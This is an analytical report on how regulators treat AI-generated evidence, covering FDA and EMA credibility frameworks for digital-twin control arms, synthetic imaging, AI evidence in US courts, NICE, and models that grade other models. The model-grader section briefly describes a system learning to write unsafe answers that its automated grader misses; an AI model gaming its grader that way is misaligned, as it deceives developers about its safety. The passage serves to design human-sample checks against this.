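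In both designs, the question of interest is whether the drug improves the score compared with the control treatment. The decision consequence is also the same, because it doesn't depend on the model. It is rated high because, if the answer is wrong, patients will take a useless drug or go without a useful one. The designs differ only in the model's influence.

If the forecasts replace the control arm, they are the only evidence about how patients would have fared without the drug, so the model's influence and the model risk are both high. If the forecasts are a covariate, the randomised patients supply the evidence, and the forecasts only correct for chance differences between the arms. The model's influence is then low and, by analogy with the vials, the model risk is medium.

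That is arguably too severe for the covariate. The matrix reflects how much a model contributes, but not the effects of its errors. A poor forecast somewhat reduces a randomised trial's power, whereas in a single-arm trial it shifts the estimated effect.

The covariate's influence can also be higher than it looks. If the sponsor enrols 262 patients instead of 350 because it expects a correlation of 0.5, the model also becomes the main evidence for how large the trial has to be. In a borderline trial, the score may decide whether the result is significant, as in Brandt's invented case. The sponsor can reduce this influence by enrolling all 350 patients and reporting an analysis with ordinary covariates alongside the main one.

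Step 4, the longest part of the FDA's draft, covers a plan that describes the model's inputs, architecture and parameters, its training and tuning data, and its training method. The sponsor explains why these data are relevant and reliable, then tests the finished model on data not used in its development, such as data from a different trial or health system. This step leads to quite different requirements for the two designs.

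| | Forecasts as a covariate | Forecasts as the whole control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Model risk | Medium, arguably low | High |
| Test data | Past control patients who meet the new trial's entry criteria | Whole control arms from several past trials, recent enough to reflect current care |
| Main test | Correlation with the outcome, compared with that of ordinary covariates | Average forecast minus average outcome, for each control arm |
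| Acceptance criterion | Enough extra precision to support the planned sample size | An average error that is small compared with the drug's expected effect |
| Documents | Analysis plan with the locked model, and the evidence for the assumed correlation | Full credibility plan and report, with the source of all training data and the reasons for choosing it |

The FDA's list of possible performance metrics includes the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks patients who will have an event above those who won't. If every forecast were 1 point too low, neither the ranking nor the correlation with the outcome would change, so a model could score very well on both measures and still make a useless drug look 1 point better than it is. The agency also wants sponsors to describe the agreement between predicted and observed data. In a replacement arm, the important part of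 that agreement is the average error.

The number of past trials matters as well as the number of patients. Patients in one control arm share entry criteria, clinics and a period of medical practice, so even a thousand of them show the model's error under only one set of circumstances. Suppose the sponsor checks the model against five large control arms, and the errors average zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 points across arms. The 95% range for the error in the next trial is then about ±1.5 points.

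To show a true effect of 3 points despite an error of 1.5, the sponsor would need to treat about 350 patients, as many as the randomised trial enrols in both arms. If the forecasts correlate 0.5 with the treated patients' outcomes, about 260 would be enough. With twenty past control arms, the range narrows to ±1.1 points, and the sponsor would need about 220 patients without that correlation or 160 with it. The replacement design can thus save patients, but mainly in diseases where many earlier trials have left usable control data, and in those diseases sponsors can usually recruit a control arm.

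The FDA describes five possible responses if the evidence falls short at step 7. The sponsor can add other kinds of evidence to reduce the model's influence, test the model more rigorously or develop it on more data, introduce controls that reduce the risk, or change the modelling approach. Otherwise the sponsor has to revise the context of use or give it up.

Randomising some patients to control is the most direct way to reduce the model's influence in a replacement arm, and it makes the design a hybrid. These patients provide a check on the model, as the vial manufacturer's sample does on each batch, but a weaker one. The manufacturer can measure a vial's volume almost exactly, whereas a small control arm reveals only large errors in the forecasts, so having one is not enough to rate the model's influence as low.

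The FDA also asks for plans to maintain some models over time, since performance can change when new data differ from the training data. This advice applies mainly to manufacturing, where a model keeps running for years. A trial normally uses a model once, on locked data. But if a vendor retrains its model between trials, the earlier validation may no longer hold, and the sponsor may have to repeat some of the tests.

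### Whether the FDA should set a pass mark

The draft sets no numerical threshold for any of this. The FDA says only that acceptance criteria should be stricter for high-risk models than for low-risk ones, and it leaves sponsors to propose the values and discuss them with reviewers.

Sponsors have good reasons to want a number they could plan around. *DIA* (Eglovitch, 2026), a report from the annual meeting of the Drug Information Association, quotes the FDA's Anindita Saha as saying that the agency had heard "loud and clear" that industry wanted practical examples. *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes similar requests during the FDA's consultation on a pilot programme for AI in early trials. BIO, a biotechnology trade group, warned that poorly defined performance metrics and unclear success criteria could discourage sponsors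 from taking part. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy wanted the agency to use several core metrics consistently.

A public number would also help outsiders. At the June meeting, Saha said that the FDA cannot release everything about the AI submissions it receives because some of the information is confidential. If a sponsor and its reviewers agree in private that an average error of 1 point is acceptable, the next sponsor may never learn of it, and nobody outside the FDA can check whether it treats sponsors alike. The 5% level for the type I error rate is only a convention, but everyone knows it and can see when a trial has missed it.

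However, no single number suits every use. A minimum correlation would be informative for a model that supplies a covariate, but nearly irrelevant for one that replaces a control arm. An average error of 1 point is tolerable if a drug improves the score by 10 points, but not if the improvement is 3 points. PhRMA, which represents large drug companies, asked the FDA in the same consultation to evaluate AI tools according to their purpose. Developers may also tune a model to whatever measure the agency publishes and neglect other errors, as has already happened with fidelity scores.

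A sponsor also could not verify a threshold strict enough to match a randomised trial. Suppose a trial compares 175 treated patients with 175 generated ones, and the model's forecasts correlate 0.5 with real outcomes. The table shows how often a useless drug would appear to work at several levels of bias in its favour. The last column gives the number of real control patients the sponsor would need to measure the model's average error to within the size of that bias, with 95% confidence.

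| Bias in the drug's favour | False finding of benefit | Control patients needed to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 points | 3.1% | about 25,000 |
| 0.27 points | 4.4% | about 4,000 |
| 0.53 points | 7.2% | about 1,000 |
| 1.07 points | 17% | about 250 |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the model behaves identically in every trial. Even on that assumption, keeping the false-positive rate close to the usual 2.5% would require comparing the model with about 25,000 control patients, more than three times as many as Unlearn had for training its Alzheimer's models. Any bias threshold that most sponsors could meet would therefore allow a noticeably higher false-positive rate than a randomised trial has.

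A more workable rule would use the same measure of error for every trial but let the acceptable amount vary. The FDA could expect every sponsor of a replacement arm to report the model's average error in independent control arms, with a range for the likely error in the next trial, and to show that the drug's benefit exceeds the worst error in that range. The rule would be public and the same for everyone, but a drug with a large effect could meet it with a less accurate model. Sponsors could propose this approach under the draft, but the draft does not require it.

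### The EMA's reflection paper and the joint principles

The EMA adopted a reflection paper on AI in the life cycle of medicines in 2024. *Digital Twins in Clinical Trials*, a report from the software vendor IntuitionLabs, notes that the EMA's paper, like the FDA's draft, emphasises a defined context of use. The EMA distinguishes high patient risk, where an AI system can affect patients' safety, from high regulatory impact, where it substantially affects the regulator's decision.

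Either concern is enough to bring closer scrutiny, whereas the FDA combines influence and consequence into one rating. The FDA's model for sending participants home would pose a high risk to patients even if it had little effect on whether the drug won approval. A generated control arm poses little direct danger to participants, but the regulator's decision would depend on it almost entirely.

If a system falls into either category and the EMA has not already qualified it for the intended use, the agency is likely to want the full model architecture, the development and testing logs, the training data, and a description of how the developers processed it. Vendors that hope to keep their models confidential and provide only the scores would find this hard to satisfy. In a pivotal trial, the sponsor also has to lock the model before opening the data for analysis. The model may not keep learning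 during the trial, and an unplanned change after it is locked makes the results exploratory.

The lock applies to both covariates and generated arms, since both enter the trial's main analysis. The agency would need to know more about a model that generates an arm, because the model's quality would be the central issue. The EMA's qualification of PROCOVA shows that it can accept a covariate analysis without endorsing the model.

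On January 14, 2026, the two agencies released ten shared principles for using AI to generate evidence at every stage of a drug's life cycle. The FDA (2026) described them in its announcement letter as a foundation for good practice. Al-Faruque (2026), in *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*, identifies a risk-based approach over the whole life of a product and adherence to current AI standards as key considerations. The principles have to suit models that monitor side effects as well as models that stand in for a placebo group, so they are too broad to specify how accurate a forecast of control outcomes must be. Their main value for control arms is that a sponsor can expect both agencies to start from the intended use and its risk.

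### Where the agencies stand on generated control arms

Neither agency has endorsed generated control arms or ruled them out. In 2025 the FDA's Oncology Center of Excellence said it was open to considering digital twins as an alternative to placebo patients, but not ready to endorse them fully while the agency was still working out its policy. A speaker described the FDA as "still thinking very deeply" about them, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA 'Thinking Deeply' On 'Digital Twins' As Placebo Control*. Oncology staff also thought that patient registries, which hold data from real patients, needed more work before they could serve as external controls, though they encouraged companies to keep investing in them.

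Officials' statements in 2026 concern AI in general more than control arms. Eglovitch reports that the FDA's drug and biologics centres have received over 1,000 submissions with AI elements, compared with one in 2016. Most are in oncology. Uses in clinical trials include setting endpoints, selecting patients and predicting outcomes. Hussein Ezzeldin, a policy adviser in the drug centre, cautioned that AI models are good at finding patterns but not rare events. That weakness could affect a model-generated control arm when the outcome is rare, such as stroke in a prevention trial.

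Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official who was the drug centre's contact for the 2025 draft, has said that the centre had received over 800 AI submissions and that their uses included creating digital twins, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). This does not show that any sponsor has replaced control patients with digital twins, since a twin's forecast can also serve as a covariate.

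In April 2026 the FDA published a request for information, *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program*. It proposes a pilot in which sponsors would use AI for tasks such as recruitment, dose escalation, safety monitoring and early decisions about whether to continue. The agency says it will apply the considerations from its 2025 draft. The notice doesn't mention digital twins or control arms made from model output. It mentions historical controls only as one possible comparison for judging whether the pilot itself worked.

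Almost 240 organisations and individuals responded to the FDA's request for comment before the comment period closed on June 29, according to McGuireWoods' *Key FDA Updates*, which adds that the request imposes no new legal requirements. In *Our response to the FDA's pilot on AI in early phase trials*, Unlearn favours a pilot that focuses partly on benchmarks for digital twins. It argues that moving too fast would endanger trust, but that the field could take decades to adopt the methods unaided.

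Early trials would be a reasonable place to collect such benchmarks, because a bad forecast there does not lead directly to an approval. But Duke-Margolis thought the planned duration of three to six months was too short for what the FDA hoped to learn. It is also too short to test forecasts of a slow disease, because nobody would yet know how patients fared after a year.

The FDA does not appear to have finalised the 2025 draft by early December. In June 2026 Saha said that the agency was still working on it and had received more than 1,400 comments, according to RAPS's *DIA*, another report from the Philadelphia meeting. The drug centre's web page, *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, still lists it as a draft. In a neighbouring field, the FDA published the final M15 guidance in June, which covers planning, evaluating and documenting models in drug development, according to the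 European Medical Writers Association (EMWA, 2026).

Staff changes may slow the work further. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes the departures of Commissioner Marty Makary and chief AI officer Jeremy Walsh. Fakhouri told Bilodeau that it was unclear who now leads the agency-wide efforts. Acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas says AI remains a top priority at the FDA. Since November 2026, the agency has called AI "super intelligence" under an executive order (FDA, 2026).

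The EMA will probably clarify its position on generated arms in its paper on external controls, which is due to define "digital twins" and "synthetic data". Until then, a sponsor in Europe can rely only on the general terms of the 2024 reflection paper and on advice about its own trial.

General web searches turn up no drug approval that rested on a generated control arm. This is weak evidence, because a systematic search of the agencies' review documents for individual drugs could still find one. Unlearn's response to the pilot also suggests that there has been none. The company would have every reason to publicise such an approval, but as proof that regulators have adopted its method it cites the EMA's 2022 qualification and supportive FDA guidance from 2023, both of which concern using forecasts as a covariate.

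## Whether the same terms can govern AI-generated evidence in other decisions

The EMA and the FDA accepted forecasts as a covariate but held back on generated control arms, for statistical reasons that may also apply outside drug approval. Researchers want to test medical scanners on artificial images, and parties in court cases offer AI output as evidence. Companies use AI in submissions to the bodies that decide which drugs a health service will fund, and AI developers use one model to grade another's answers. In each case, someone has to decide when a model's output may replace an observation or a human judgment.

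### The argument from precedent

The case for extending the agencies' terms has four premises:

1. The EMA accepted Unlearn's analysis for randomised trials although it would not vouch for the accuracy of any forecasting model.
2. It could do so because randomisation keeps the trial's conclusion valid even if the model is wrong.
3. This protection justified the acceptance, and it does not depend on the subject being a drug.
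4. Some other decisions have an equivalent protection.

If all four conditions hold, other decisions can accept AI output without proof that the model is accurate. Decisions without the protection need evidence that the model is accurate enough for its intended use, the harder test that generated control arms face.

The EMA's committee stated the substance of premises 1 and 2 in its opinion. Premises 3 and 4 and the conclusion are inferences from its decision that neither agency has drawn.

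Premise 3 is the easiest to dispute, because the agencies may only have accepted a new input to ANCOVA, a familiar method. Their decisions would then be no guide to fields that have no such method. But the EMA limited its acceptance to randomised trials. ANCOVA is just as familiar in trials without randomisation, so its familiarity alone was not enough for the agency.

Under premise 4, a protection counts as equivalent if people randomly select some of the cases the decision is about, establish the true outcomes of those cases without the model, and use those outcomes to correct the model's errors, however large. Prediction-powered inference, which measures a model's average error on real cases and corrects for it, meets this standard. Including some real cases is not enough. A hybrid control arm includes real patients, but its artificial records can still bias the result because the analysis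 treats them as real.

Under this argument, decision-makers can still accept unprotected evidence. The FDA, for example, approved eflornithine based on an external control arm. But without the protection, whoever offers the AI output has to show how large its errors are likely to be.

The same terms can more easily govern AI-generated evidence in other decisions if somebody can count the model's errors over many similar decisions, and if somebody other than the developer can demand the data and the model. It also matters who is harmed by a mistake. A bad prognostic score reduces the statistical power of the sponsor's own trial, but flawed generated controls harm patients if they help a useless drug win approval.

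### Synthetic images in trials of imaging devices

A team led by Virginia Tech published a statistical tool in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* for checking whether AI-generated images could stand in for patients' images in trials. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Building trust in AI-generated health data* (2026), trials of new imaging devices can take years and cost millions of dollars, and the FDA is exploring synthetic data that might shorten them to months. The tool combines statistics with computational topology, which describes an image by features such as its connected regions and holes. The researchers tested it by comparing synthetic mammograms with real patients' data at different radiation doses. They are discussing with the FDA how to adapt it for evaluations before and after a device reaches the market, and the agency's device centre is among the funders.

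This is evidence that the FDA is interested, but not that it has accepted trials on synthetic images. Yulia Gel, one of the researchers, says that such trials should reach "the same conclusions we would get with real people". That standard concerns the validity of a trial's conclusions, but the tool measures how closely images resemble each other. The article does not report how often a trial on images that passed the check would reach a wrong conclusion.

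A small error in the synthetic images could mislead a trial. Suppose radiologists find 80% of tumours on images from an old scanner, and a new scanner is no better. The generator draws tumours slightly too sharply in the new scanner's images, so radiologists find 84% of them. With 1,000 synthetic tumour images per scanner, an ordinary statistical test would declare the new scanner better about 64% of the time. With 5,000 per scanner, it would do so almost every time, and generating the extra images costs little.

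Kulynych and colleagues explain why checking that synthetic data generally resemble real data cannot rule this out. Developers can compare the two on a chosen set of analyses, but good agreement on those rarely guarantees agreement on any other. The researchers describe the US Census Bureau's release of 2020 census data as a better model. The Bureau published artificial records that preserve a carefully chosen set of population statistics, so users can rely on results within that set.

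For a scanner, the equivalent would be to validate the synthetic images for the exact comparison the trial will make. This is difficult because the manufacturer needs real images from the new scanner, which the synthetic trial is supposed to avoid collecting. Measuring radiologists' detection rate on the new scanner to within 4 percentage points would take about 380 real images with tumours.

Imaging has some advantages over drug trials, although this is an inference from how the devices work, not a claim by the researchers. A simulation can put the same artificial patient through both scanners, so errors in the patient's anatomy should largely cancel, as errors do when a generator supplies both arms of a trial. The remaining errors would be in imitating the scanners, and engineers can look for those by scanning physical test objects on the real machines. Hospitals can also count some errors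 later, when missed cancers come to light, but those patients are harmed by the delay.

A manufacturer could obtain the stronger protection by scanning a random sample of the intended patients on both machines and using their images to correct the synthetic result. The FDA could then worry less about the generator's quality, as the EMA did with prognostic scores. Without these scans, the generator's quality is the central issue and the model risk is high.

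### Machine-generated evidence in US courts

Under Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that calls an expert must show it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts, and reliably applies reliable methods. If the expert used an AI program, the rule covers the program too. But a party can also offer AI output without an expert, for example through a witness who ran a facial recognition search but doesn't know how the software works. Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) explains that Rule 702 does not clearly apply in such cases.

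The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, proposed a Rule 707 that would apply the standards for expert testimony to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. The public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. A few saw no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association wrote that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

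The committee revised the rule in May 2026 but did not advance it. The new draft covers only artificial intelligence and requires the party offering the evidence to notify its opponent. An expert must ordinarily explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a court could rely on other proof in exceptional circumstances. The committee that oversees all the federal rules also took no action in June.

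The revised rule may never take effect. The evidence committee scheduled a symposium for October on whether it is needed, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission from LCJ, a group of corporate and defence lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The Canadian province of Ontario is going ahead with rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes. Its Civil Rules Committee has drafted them and expected to have their text in November, according to Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026).

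US courts can admit AI output without a new rule. Some critics feared that Rule 707 would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt writes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, in an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). He would extend the hearsay rule, which generally stops witnesses from reporting what another person told them, to statements by AI. The committee thought the existing hearsay rule probably did not apply, because its remedy is to cross-examine the speaker and nobody can cross-examine a program.

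The explanatory note to the revised draft resembles the FDA's approach to credibility, though the committee does not draw the comparison. Under the note, judges would consider whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the process in sufficiently similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party had access to the system. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, an expert could describe its training and point to validation studies that show a low error rate. Like the FDA, the committee gives no figure for how low the rate must be.

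The condition about similar circumstances matters because the same error rate can mean very different things in different settings. Suppose a facial recognition program wrongly matches two different people once in 100,000 comparisons. That is impressive if the police compare a photograph with one suspect. If they search a database of 1 million faces, they can expect about 10 false matches. Even if the culprit is in the database and the program finds the right face, without other evidence each person it matches has only about a 1 in 11 chance of being the culprit.

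A court cannot create the protection that randomisation gives a clinical trial. A case usually concerns one past event, so there is no randomly selected group of comparable cases with known outcomes that could be used to correct the program's answer. Testers can count a program's errors on photographs of known people, but courts seldom find out which of their own decisions were wrong. By this argument, AI evidence in court requires validation for the specific use.

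Mistakes also harm different people in a criminal case. If a prosecutor's program makes a false match, the defendant may go to prison because of a system the prosecutor chose. The defendant needs access to the program to test it, and the committee's note mentions research licences as one way to provide that access. The note also suggests that judges tell juries not to assume evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. Such a warning can make jurors more cautious, but it gives them no information about how often the program is wrong.

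### NICE and the decision to fund a drug

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses whether treatments are worth their cost to the health service in England. It published its position on AI methods in August 2024, according to *Where Is AI in Evidence Synthesis for NICE HTA Submissions?*, a study of companies' submissions. NICE position statements are preliminary guidance for methods still in development, as Sonabend-Friend (2026) explains in *Guidance and plans for AI at NICE*.

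In *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting*, NICE accepts AI in principle but expects a company to use it only where it has demonstrable value, and to present more explainable methods first if they could be robust. The company remains accountable for everything it submits. NICE considers it higher-risk to use AI to estimate how much better one treatment is than another, because the estimate could strongly influence the decision. It expects the company to test how much the estimate depends on its assumptions and to compare it with the results of other suitable methods and the available clinical evidence.

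Ideally, NICE would also like the company to plan simulations in advance and have someone independent run them, blind to outcomes. An analyst could take the patients' baseline data without their outcomes, invent outcomes under a known treatment effect, and see whether the AI method recovers that effect. Repeating this thousands of times with an effect of zero would show how often the method finds a benefit that isn't there. This tests the statistics but not exchangeability. If the real patients differ in something that nobody measured, the simulation will reveal the problem only if the analyst thought to include it.

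NICE's supporting document, *How this position statement was developed*, mentions that AI can produce synthetic data and generate external control arms, perhaps where a placebo arm would be unethical. NICE adds that describing a use does not mean endorsing it.

Firmer rules may come soon. In its 2026/27 delivery plan, *Unlocking Growth by Enabling Safe AI Innovation*, NICE commits to developing a best-practice framework for AI in evidence generation by March 2027. NICE also says it believes companies already use AI for several purposes in this kind of assessment.

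NICE has to compare a new drug with the treatment that patients would otherwise receive. The drug's randomised trials often lack that comparison, because a trial designed for approval may have used a placebo or a different drug. If a trial did include it, an AI forecast could be used as a covariate under the EMA's terms. Otherwise, the company has to combine separate trials or use data from patients outside them, and an AI method used for this lacks the protection of a randomised comparison.

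Bias too small to affect a significance test can still change a NICE decision, because value for money depends on the size of the benefit. NICE measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. Suppose a drug costs £24,000 more per patient than current care, and the health service will pay up to £30,000 per QALY. Generated control patients suggest a gain of 1 QALY, which is acceptable at £24,000 per QALY. If those patients do 0.25 QALYs worse than real ones would, the true gain is 0.75 QALYs at £32,000 per QALY, which is over the limit even though the drug works.

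NICE can ask for the data and the model and reject a case that depends on them. It has less chance to learn from its mistakes, because each drug gets only a few decisions and nobody observes how the same patients would have fared on the older treatment. If a drug proves poor value, other patients lose care that the money could have paid for. The company gains from such an error, so NICE has good reason to want independent simulations.

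### Models that grade other models

Developers of AI systems need to know how often a system answers correctly or behaves unsafely. Human grading is slow and expensive, so developers often have another model grade the answers. These model graders make systematic errors, such as preferring longer answers, and grading more answers does not remove those errors. No equivalent of the EMA's qualification procedure appears to exist for model graders, so what follows applies the argument to them and does not describe current rules.

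A developer can get the full protection here by having people grade a random sample of the answers without seeing the model's grades, then using prediction-powered inference to correct the model's estimate. Suppose a model grades 10,000 answers and marks 8% as unsafe. People grade another 500 answers from the same source. The model marks 40 of these as unsafe and the people mark 60. They agree on 35, so the model missed 25 unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 5.

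| Method | Estimated share of unsafe answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model's grades of 10,000 answers | 8% | 7.5–8.5% |
| People's grades of 500 answers | 12% | 9.2–14.8% |
| Model's grades, corrected by the people's grades | 12% | 9.8–14.2% |

The interval from the model's grades alone is the narrowest, but it excludes the estimate from the human grades. After the correction, the 500 human grades provide as much information as about 850 would alone. A worse model would widen the corrected interval without biasing it. The EMA accepted prognostic scores on the same terms, which don't require showing that the model is accurate.

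The correction applies only to the kind of answers the people sampled. Suppose the developer trains a new version of the system against the same grader, and the grader now marks only 5% of answers as unsafe. Adding the old correction of 4 points gives 9%. But the new version may have learned to write unsafe answers that this grader misses, so the true share could still be 12%. The developer needs a new human sample for each version, as a sponsor needs new randomised controls for each trial. To compare two systems, it needs a sample from both.

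A small sample can also miss rare failures. If 1 answer in 1,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 500 has about a 61% chance of containing none, and a grader that misses every dangerous answer would then appear to need no correction. Even when the sample contains none, the true rate could be as high as 0.6%. Developers can look for rare failures by having people check the answers that seem most suspicious, but estimating how often these failures occur requires a much larger sample, or one that deliberately includes more risky cases, with a correction for their overrepresentation.

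The corrected estimate is also only as accurate as the human grades. A control patient's outcome does not depend on anyone's forecast, but a person grading a long computer program can miss an error, and the correction would then carry that mistake into the estimate.

### Who can insist on real data

The four decisions differ in how easily anyone could obtain real comparison data and in who has the authority to require them.

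| Decision | Real comparison data | Chance to count errors | Who can demand data and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner trial on synthetic images | Possible with a sample of real patients | Good once hospitals use the scanner | FDA |
| AI output in a US court | None for the event in dispute | Only in tests outside the case | Judge, and the opponent to some extent |
| AI estimate in a NICE submission | Available if a trial used the right comparison | Poor | NICE |
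| Model grading an AI system | Cheap, from a random human sample | Good for common failures | Often nobody outside the developer |

The safeguard for model grading, having people grade a random sample, is the easiest to arrange, but readers of a published score usually have no power to ask for it. A customer or government that relies on such scores could require it before buying or approving the system. In court, a judge can exclude evidence until a party explains it, but cannot order a sample of outcomes that would correct the program's answer.

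### Objections

A trial can assign treatments by chance and observe what happens, but a court cannot rerun a crime. This is a good objection to using the covariate decision in court, so such cases need validation instead. However, the protection requires only that chance selects which real outcomes correct the model, and an evaluator can do this by drawing answers at random, without assigning any treatment. Medicine cannot always randomise either. Where it has relied on external controls, the agencies have asked for large effects, objective outcomes and a plan made in advance. A court or health service can ask for something close to the first two: a result that a plausible error could not overturn, and a test whose answer is known.

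Another objection is that refusing imperfect evidence also causes deaths. A useful drug may reach patients years late, or a better scanner may stay out of hospitals. Suppose 100 drugs go through the example trial and 10 of them work. Randomised trials with 80% power would pass 8 useful drugs and about 2 useless ones. If all the controls were generated patients who did 1 point worse than real ones, the trials would pass nearly 10 useful drugs and about 14 useless ones.

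That is a bad exchange where randomised trials are possible. If the alternative is no trial, as it may be for a very rare and fatal disease, some patients would reasonably accept 14 useless drugs to get 10 useful ones, provided the drugs were not too harmful. The objection can therefore justify a higher error rate but not an unknown one, because nobody can weigh the two kinds of harm without an estimate of the model's error. Instead of refusing AI output or accepting it alone, decision-makers can often ask for a small sample of real cases, which costs far less than a full study.

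The third worry is that vendors advertise approval for one use as approval for others. This has already happened with the EMA's opinion on PROCOVA, which Hill's article presented as an opinion on digital twins. The evidence committee lists "function creep", the use of a process for unintended purposes, among its concerns about AI in court. NICE's disclaimer about endorsement addresses the same risk.

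A vendor could misuse this precedent by truthfully telling a court or a hospital that a European regulator accepted a method without vouching for the AI model behind it, while leaving out that every trial had randomised controls. Regulators can make this harder by stating the condition in the same sentence as the acceptance, as the EMA did when it added "randomised". They cannot control how others quote them, so a buyer or judge who is told of the precedent should ask which real cases will correct the model's errors in the proposed use.
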